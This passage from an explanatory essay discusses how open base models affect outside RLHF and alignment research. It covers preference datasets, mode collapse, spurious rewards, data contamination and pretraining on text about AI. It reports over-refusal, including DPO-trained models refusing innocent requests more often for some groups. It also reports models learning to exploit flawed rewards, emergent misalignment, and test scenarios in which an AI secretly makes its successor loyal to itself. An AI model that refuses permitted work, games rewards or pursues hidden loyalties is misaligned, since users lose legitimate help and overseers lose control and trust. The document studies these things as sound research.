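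But once one group releases its data, everyone else can use it. OpenAI released its comparisons in 2020, and Anthropic released its helpful-and-harmless dataset in 2022. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) reports over 1,000 citations of Anthropic's dataset and more than 200 models trained on it. The model count comes from the hosting site Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, so many of them may be unrelated to safety research.

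The timing here better supports the claim about base models. Anthropic's data had been public for most of a year when LLaMA came out, and outsiders had done little with it. Nine weeks after LLaMA's release, StableVicuna's developers had trained a LLaMA-based chatbot on that data. The data had evidently not been enough on its own, although trlX and ChatGPT had also appeared during that year.

Public data had problems that a better base model couldn't fix. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations in Anthropic's data in which raters had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They judged 11.8% of the chosen answers acceptable because the assistant refused or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but better than the alternative. Anthropic had asked the raters only which answer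 was worse, so a model trained on these choices could learn to give useless answers instead of refusing or explaining the harm.

The raters had also written the provocative prompts themselves, without a definition of harm. The prompts ranged from questions about violent crimes to one about what the assistant would write in alphabet soup. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three base models on the dataset with DPO, and the trained models refused innocent requests more often for some demographic groups than for others.

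They did this with GPT-2 Large, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT. They deliberately chose old models because newer ones might already have had some safety training, which would have made it unclear where a refusal came from. A stronger, more recent base model could therefore have been a worse choice for this study.

Another limitation is that preference data don't always transfer between models. Kutalev and Markoff trained a reward model on answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and others. On pairs of answers from their own model, it agreed with human raters 56% of the time, slightly better than chance. When the better of two summaries was the shorter one, it was right 34% of the time. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, say that their reward models work well across different models and can save others the cost of new labels. The difference may depend on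 how similar the models' answers are, but these results aren't enough to tell.

By late 2023, researchers could also download large datasets that GPT-4 had labelled, such as UltraFeedback and Nectar. Hugging Face used UltraFeedback and DPO to turn Mistral 7B into a chat assistant, Zephyr, within about a month of the model's release. The shortage of labels was by then mostly over for research on general chatbots.

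Collecting human labels remained a bottleneck for studies of the raters themselves, such as a test of whether the choice of raters makes a model politically biased. GPT-4's labels can't replace those of real people in such studies.

### Evaluation and AlpacaFarm's list of obstacles

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm to address three obstacles: the cost of labels, the lack of trustworthy evaluation, and the lack of tested reference implementations. The list omits base models, which most of the same people had still counted as an obstacle when they built Alpaca two months earlier. It covers what they lacked once they had LLaMA, which fits Zheng and colleagues' account of one obstacle replacing another.

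Evaluation held up even the summarisation work, since eleven months passed between the GPT-J tutorial and Havrilla and colleagues' human judgements of similar models.

General assistants are harder to evaluate because people can ask them anything. Dubois and colleagues wanted to test their assistants on real requests, but for privacy reasons they couldn't publish the ones they had collected from a public demonstration of Alpaca. They combined 805 instructions from five public collections, chosen to resemble those requests, and had simulated annotators compare each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. The systems ranked in nearly the same order on the public instructions as on the private requests.

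In this test, some alternatives to PPO that had worked well on simpler tasks did less well than PPO on general instructions. A group without a good evaluation could have picked one of these methods and blamed its base model for the disappointing result.

Chatbots became easier to evaluate in spring 2023, when researchers began using GPT-4 as a judge within weeks of LLaMA's release, but only on qualities that GPT-4 can judge. Measuring whether a model misleads people still requires human participants, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

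### What outsiders got wrong through an API

Companies could have given outsiders better access without publishing any weights. In 2022, OpenAI's customers could already compare GPT-3 with its instruction-trained successors and see the probability of each token. With query access alone, janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, documented a loss of variety in text-davinci-002's outputs (*Mysteries of mode collapse*, 2022).

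When janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, its response was almost always that there was no one answer, and it often gave individual tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while GPT-3's answers were spread fairly evenly. janus also raised the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

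The post's original title attributed text-davinci-002's odd behaviour to RLHF, but janus then learned from several sources that the model had not been trained with RLHF. For months janus had discussed the behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. The only public hint was a side note in which OpenAI said the models in its API used a "similar but slightly different" training method.

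OpenAI soon published more details, which readers discussed under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. It had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The next version, text-davinci-003, was the one trained with PPO. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then reported that text-davinci-002 had lost more variety than the RLHF model.

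Even this didn't rule out RLHF as a cause. Jan Leike of OpenAI had told a reader who asked that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned the behavior from their outputs.

The immediate problem was a lack of information, since one clear sentence from OpenAI would have prevented the original mistake. Finding the cause was harder because, as another reader pointed out, outsiders couldn't know what data the GPT-3 models were trained on. The same reader said a proper test would mean training several models with different methods on known data.

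Kirk and colleagues did an experiment of this kind about a year later with LLaMA-7B. They found less variety in the model's outputs after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, the opposite of what the comparison of OpenAI's two models had suggested. Their experiment separated the effect of the training method from everything else, which nobody could do through the API, though it can't show what happened inside OpenAI's models. The experiment is good evidence that access to a trainable model made a difference, although a company could in principle have provided that access while keeping the model on its own servers.

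### Fine-tuning through an API

Starting in 2021, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3 on their own examples, and it added GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It also gave some academic researchers access to fine-tuning for GPT-4.

That is enough for expert iteration, a simple kind of feedback training in which a researcher samples many answers from the model, has a reward model pick the best ones, and fine-tunes the model on those. The reward model can run on the researcher's own computer. In principle, an outside group could have combined GPT-3 with a reward model built on GPT-J well before LLaMA, with a method similar to the one OpenAI used for text-davinci-002. This counts against the strict claim that open base models were necessary. However, the approach would have been expensive, and Dubois and colleagues later found that PPO worked better than expert iteration.

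PPO was impossible through such a service, because it requires the user to control each update and calculate it from rewards. The company also sees the training data and can reject it, which is a problem for studies of sabotage by raters. Experiments are hard to repeat once the company retires the model, as OpenAI did with text-davinci-003 in January 2024.

These limits depend mostly on what companies choose to offer. Tinker, a service Thinking Machines launched in 2025, lets users write their own training procedure, including reinforcement learning, while the company runs the hardware. It started with open-weight models, but a company could offer the same service for a model whose weights it keeps private.

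### Licences, misuse and staged release

Downloadable weights can come with restrictions too. Llama 2's licence prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. In a reply to Rudi on the Alignment Forum, Zac Hatfield-Dodds listed safety projects that this ruled out when they involved other model families. Researchers could not use Llama 2 to provide feedback for training another model, or train a smaller model on text Llama 2 wrote, which is an inexpensive first test of a new technique. They also could not use it to label another model's internal features if the labels would help improve that model.

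Hatfield-Dodds expected many individuals to do these things anyway, since people had widely ignored the first LLaMA's licence. Organisations had more reason to fear legal action from Meta, so the restriction most affected universities and nonprofits, which do much of the outside safety research. Meta relaxed the restriction in 2024 with Llama 3.1.

The main objection to open weights is misuse. Anyone can download them, including people who will remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser and wrote working exploits.

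The objection applies mainly to the strongest models. Most of the RLHF experiments described so far used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, which are far less capable than Mythos. But studying more advanced deception will require more capable models, and the case for releasing those openly is weaker.

Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A developer might start with a monitored API, then offer hosted fine-tuning or give access to vetted defenders, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. The company wants the stages to move quickly, because defenders learn little of use from an outdated model. It released the weights of its own Inkling models after internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and an attempt to bring out their most harmful abilities through fine-tuning. It concluded that the models were unlikely to add much risk beyond existing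 open-weight models.

Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in this plan. Hosted fine-tuning could still replace open weights for a lot of RLHF research if it included the base model as well as the finished assistant and let researchers train on their own rewards.

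## How far results on open base models carry over

An experiment on an open base model such as LLaMA-7B matters for safety mainly if other models, including the ones companies sell, would respond similarly to the same training. There are several reasons to doubt that they would.

### Base models that have already read chatbot answers

Pythia and the first LLaMA learned mostly from text that had nothing to do with chatbots. Developers now often finish pretraining with a shorter stage, called midtraining, in which selected material replaces much of the web text. They still call the result a base model because it learns only by predicting the next token, but some of the text may be instructions followed by good answers.

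Alibaba mixed "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into Qwen2's pretraining, according to its report on the model. It also used earlier Qwen models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. Chatbot answers can also enter pretraining data by accident, because people have posted them online since late 2022 and web crawls pick them up.

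*Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares three base models with their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. An answer counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat versions 90%.

Leaked chatbot answers can't be the full explanation. LLaMA-7B, whose training text predates ChatGPT, refused about half of the requests. In a follow-up check in the comments, Pythia-12B refused 13% when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when the prompt opened with the chatbot Vicuna's standing instructions (its system prompt), which describe a helpful and polite assistant. However, Pythia's answers were often nonsense, and many of its refusals were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help. People often write "sorry, I can't help with that"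 online, so a text predictor can produce it without safety training.

This makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose feedback training produces a chatbot that refuses 90% of harmful requests. The training added 77 percentage points if the base model refused 13%, but only 42 if it refused 48%. If the second base model learned to refuse from an older chatbot's answers, the "before" measurement already includes part of the effect of feedback training, so the comparison understates what such training does. Compared with Pythia using the Vicuna prompt, the same chatbot would even seem to have become less cautious. Using old models, as Chehbouni and colleagues did, helps, but the 13% comes from an old model, so even these refuse some harmful requests before feedback training.

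Base models can also differ internally when their refusal rates are similar. The same post reports an experiment on the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length 1, the formula

c′ = c − (c · r̂) r̂

removes it from an activation c. In the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models this almost eliminated refusals, which suggests that chat training strengthens a mechanism the base model already has. In the LLaMA-7B base model it didn't work, although it did work in Vicuna, the chatbot built on LLaMA. A researcher asking how training teaches a model to refuse could therefore get a different answer from an older base model than from a newer one. With only three models, it's unclear whether chatbot text is the reason. LLaMA-7B was also less capable than newer models.

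### Results that hold for one model family

The clearest warning against relying on one model family comes from work on mathematical reasoning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse substitutes, and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
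|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Shao and colleagues found that training a Qwen model on maths problems with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The same training did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers also tried two published methods that use very little supervision, and both worked on Qwen models but mostly failed on the others.

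In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a detail of GRPO. For each token, the algorithm maximises

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, Â is the advantage of the answer it belongs to, and ε is a small limit on the size of the change. With random rewards, the advantages average out to zero, so one would expect no overall effect. But the limit works unevenly. If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.1 stops getting a push upwards once it reaches 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never holds it back. The result is that training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

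Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in Python-like code, without running it. It did this in 65% of its answers before training with random rewards and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest, so using code more often raised its score. Random rewards can't help a model in this way if it has no useful habit to strengthen.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In one case, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question correctly and gave the right answer, 7. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on a test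 published after Qwen2.5.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards still improved Qwen's performance on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They also found that Qwen's base models do much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template, so part of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning came from the model adapting to the template. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt format.

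The cause is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, points out that the studies used different prompts, limits and models. It also cites calculations in which the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to explain the gains.

Whatever the cause, Qwen's behaviour could mislead safety researchers. Someone studying how many careless raters RLHF can tolerate might add random labels, see Qwen's scores keep rising, and conclude that careless raters do no harm. A study of how to detect a bad reward could go wrong in the same way. Model families also differ in how readily they learn to misbehave. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning to exploit a flawed reward, even after researchers primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

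Shao et al. and Wu et al. both recommend repeating experiments on several model families. This is affordable, since adding two families costs a few hundred dollars per condition at the earlier estimate of $100 to $200 for a PPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model. A run with random rewards is also a useful control because it shows how much of a gain is unrelated to the reward under study.

Reward overoptimisation carries over well between model families, since researchers have found it in GPT-3, Pythia, OPT and LLaMA models. Many other safety results come from only one family. Agreement between families is weaker evidence than it looks if the models were all trained on the same web pages and the same leaked chatbot answers.

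Comparing model families requires similar starting points, which can be hard to find. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and found that the two models' performance on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. But the Qwen model was a base model and the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, so the difference in results may not be due to model family.

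### When nobody outside knows the training data

Wu and colleagues had to infer what was in Qwen's training data from the text it could reproduce, because Alibaba has not published the data. Some researchers get around this by adding data of their own. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes adding five copies of test questions during extra pretraining of small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. The copies inflated the models' test scores, but the effect gradually faded as pretraining continued on other text. This design shows the effect of the added copies, but outsiders still can't fully check what the models were trained on beforehand.

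With a fully open model, researchers can look for the point in training where a behaviour appears. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where random rewards start to improve accuracy, using saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and newly generated arithmetic problems. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones had only a weak effect. Once midtraining began, some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy.

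Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards, to rule out that the later model had simply written better answers to learn from. One checkpoint came from the end of ordinary pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other from just 5 billion tokens into midtraining.

| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, start of midtraining |
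|---|---|---|
| Model at end of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Model at start of midtraining | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, so the model itself had changed. Its best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but most runs improved little, so the averages are much lower. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards give no *reliable* gain on clean problems. Memorised test questions can't explain gains on new problems, although they may still explain much of the MATH-500 results.

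In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training apparently made an existing way of working easier to trigger, since it included no problems to solve and the reward carried no information.

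Base models with the same test score can respond differently to further training. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems, but after training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. An outside group with only a model's final weights can't find out which part of its earlier training made it so responsive.

Few models allow this kind of work. Pythia does, but it dates from 2023 and had no midtraining. The *OLMo 2* page from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) lists open data, code, recipes and checkpoints for models with up to 32 billion parameters. Ai2's later Olmo 3 comes in 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Wolfe explains in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that people can retrain these from scratch, but also notes that Olmo 3 lags behind the best models.

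On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share an architecture and training recipe. They come with code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training, so a researcher can resume training from a checkpoint with different data. Ai2 says it made the new suite because language models have changed substantially since Pythia came out in 2023. Olmicro should be good for finding out when a behaviour first appears. Because its models are small, it's less likely to help with studying behaviours that need a capable model, such as misleading a careful rater.

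### Varying the pretraining data

Some questions require training a new base model for each condition, such as whether pretraining on text about dangerous AI makes a model behave like the AI described. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. Training each model from scratch, including the later chat training, took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which they estimated cost $35,000.

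The four models differed only in the text about AI they saw before fine-tuning. One model learned from ordinary data, and another from data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). All four then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

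Each test scenario had two options, one of them misaligned but tempting. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents covered. The prompt for the fine-tuned models included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

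| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 9% |

The effect of the good examples also appeared on 1,503 questions with no matching documents, where the base model's rate fell from 40% to 6%. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks also fell, by two to four percentage points. A researcher who ran identical preference training on each finished base model would have got very different assistants, and could not have told why if the developer had kept the data secret.

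The third row is odd because the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining ended up better than the ordinary one. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished model was worse, at 42%. They suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target, but they trained only one model per condition, so chance could explain part of the result.

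Good examples worked about as well when added late. An ordinary base model trained on another billion tokens, half of them good examples, also finished at 9%. Those extra tokens are less than 1/500 of the full training and should take about 36 GPU-hours, or roughly $65 at the same rental price, not counting the cost of writing the documents. So outsiders could run much of this experiment on a downloaded base model. They couldn't run the filtered condition, because nobody can remove text that a model has already learned from, and they would have missed the reversal in the third row.

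The size of the benefit is uncertain, partly because the models chose between two written options and never had to act. The released OLMo 2 7B assistant, which had no such documents added, chose the misaligned option 8% of the time under the same prompt, so the added documents may mostly make up for weaker later training. A December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* also reported that unrelated fine-tuning pushed some models back to their base models' misalignment rates. That pattern disappeared with about 100 times as much fine-tuning data, and the team concluded that they had mostly been "reading tea leaves".

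### How far open experiments are from the strongest models

People often measure the gap between open and closed models in months, as in the earlier estimate of four to seven months for cyber tasks. A gap of that length now represents a larger difference in capability than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, so six months now covers about as much progress as eleven months did before.

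Most outside experiments use models that are much further behind the frontier than the best open models are. Kimi K2.5 has about 150 times as many parameters as the models that Tice and colleagues trained. Even at the same size, the models a research group can pretrain differ greatly from those it can download. After fine-tuning, Tice and colleagues' ordinary model solved 35% of the problems on a grade-school mathematics test, compared with 27% for Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and 86% for Olmo 3 7B. A group that needs control over the pretraining data may therefore have to accept a model that is years behind.

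Some groups are moving to larger models. Kyle O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, writes that the team now runs midtraining experiments on Nemotron 3 120B, an open model from Nvidia. He adds that this takes much more effort and computing than training small adapters, and that each experiment takes longer to produce results.

Leading companies also use far more reinforcement learning than these studies do. Tice and colleagues used none, only supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks pretraining has a minor influence on a finished model's alignment and later training matters much more. If so, the difference between 34% and 9% could shrink or vanish after months of reinforcement learning, a possibility the experiment didn't test.

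Results from inside AI companies give some idea of what carries over to small models. Outsiders quickly reproduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, but mostly on Qwen2.5. Work on random rewards and memorised questions has made it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from learning to reason.

Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, seems to occur across a wide range of model sizes. Tice and colleagues cite work that found it in realistic post-training, and they studied it in their own 6.9-billion-parameter models, where adding documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent it. They produced it with supervised training on risky advice, so their result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would cause it in a model that small.

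By contrast, the alignment tax that Bai and colleagues measured in Anthropic's small models did not carry over to its large ones.

Results that show a failure is possible probably carry over best. If RLHF can teach a 7-billion-parameter model to exploit a reward, developers of larger models have good reason to look for the same behaviour. Failing to find a problem in a small model is much less informative, since the model may be incapable of the behaviour. Exact numbers, such as the point at which overoptimisation begins or the share of wrong answers that people accept, are the least likely to hold for another model.
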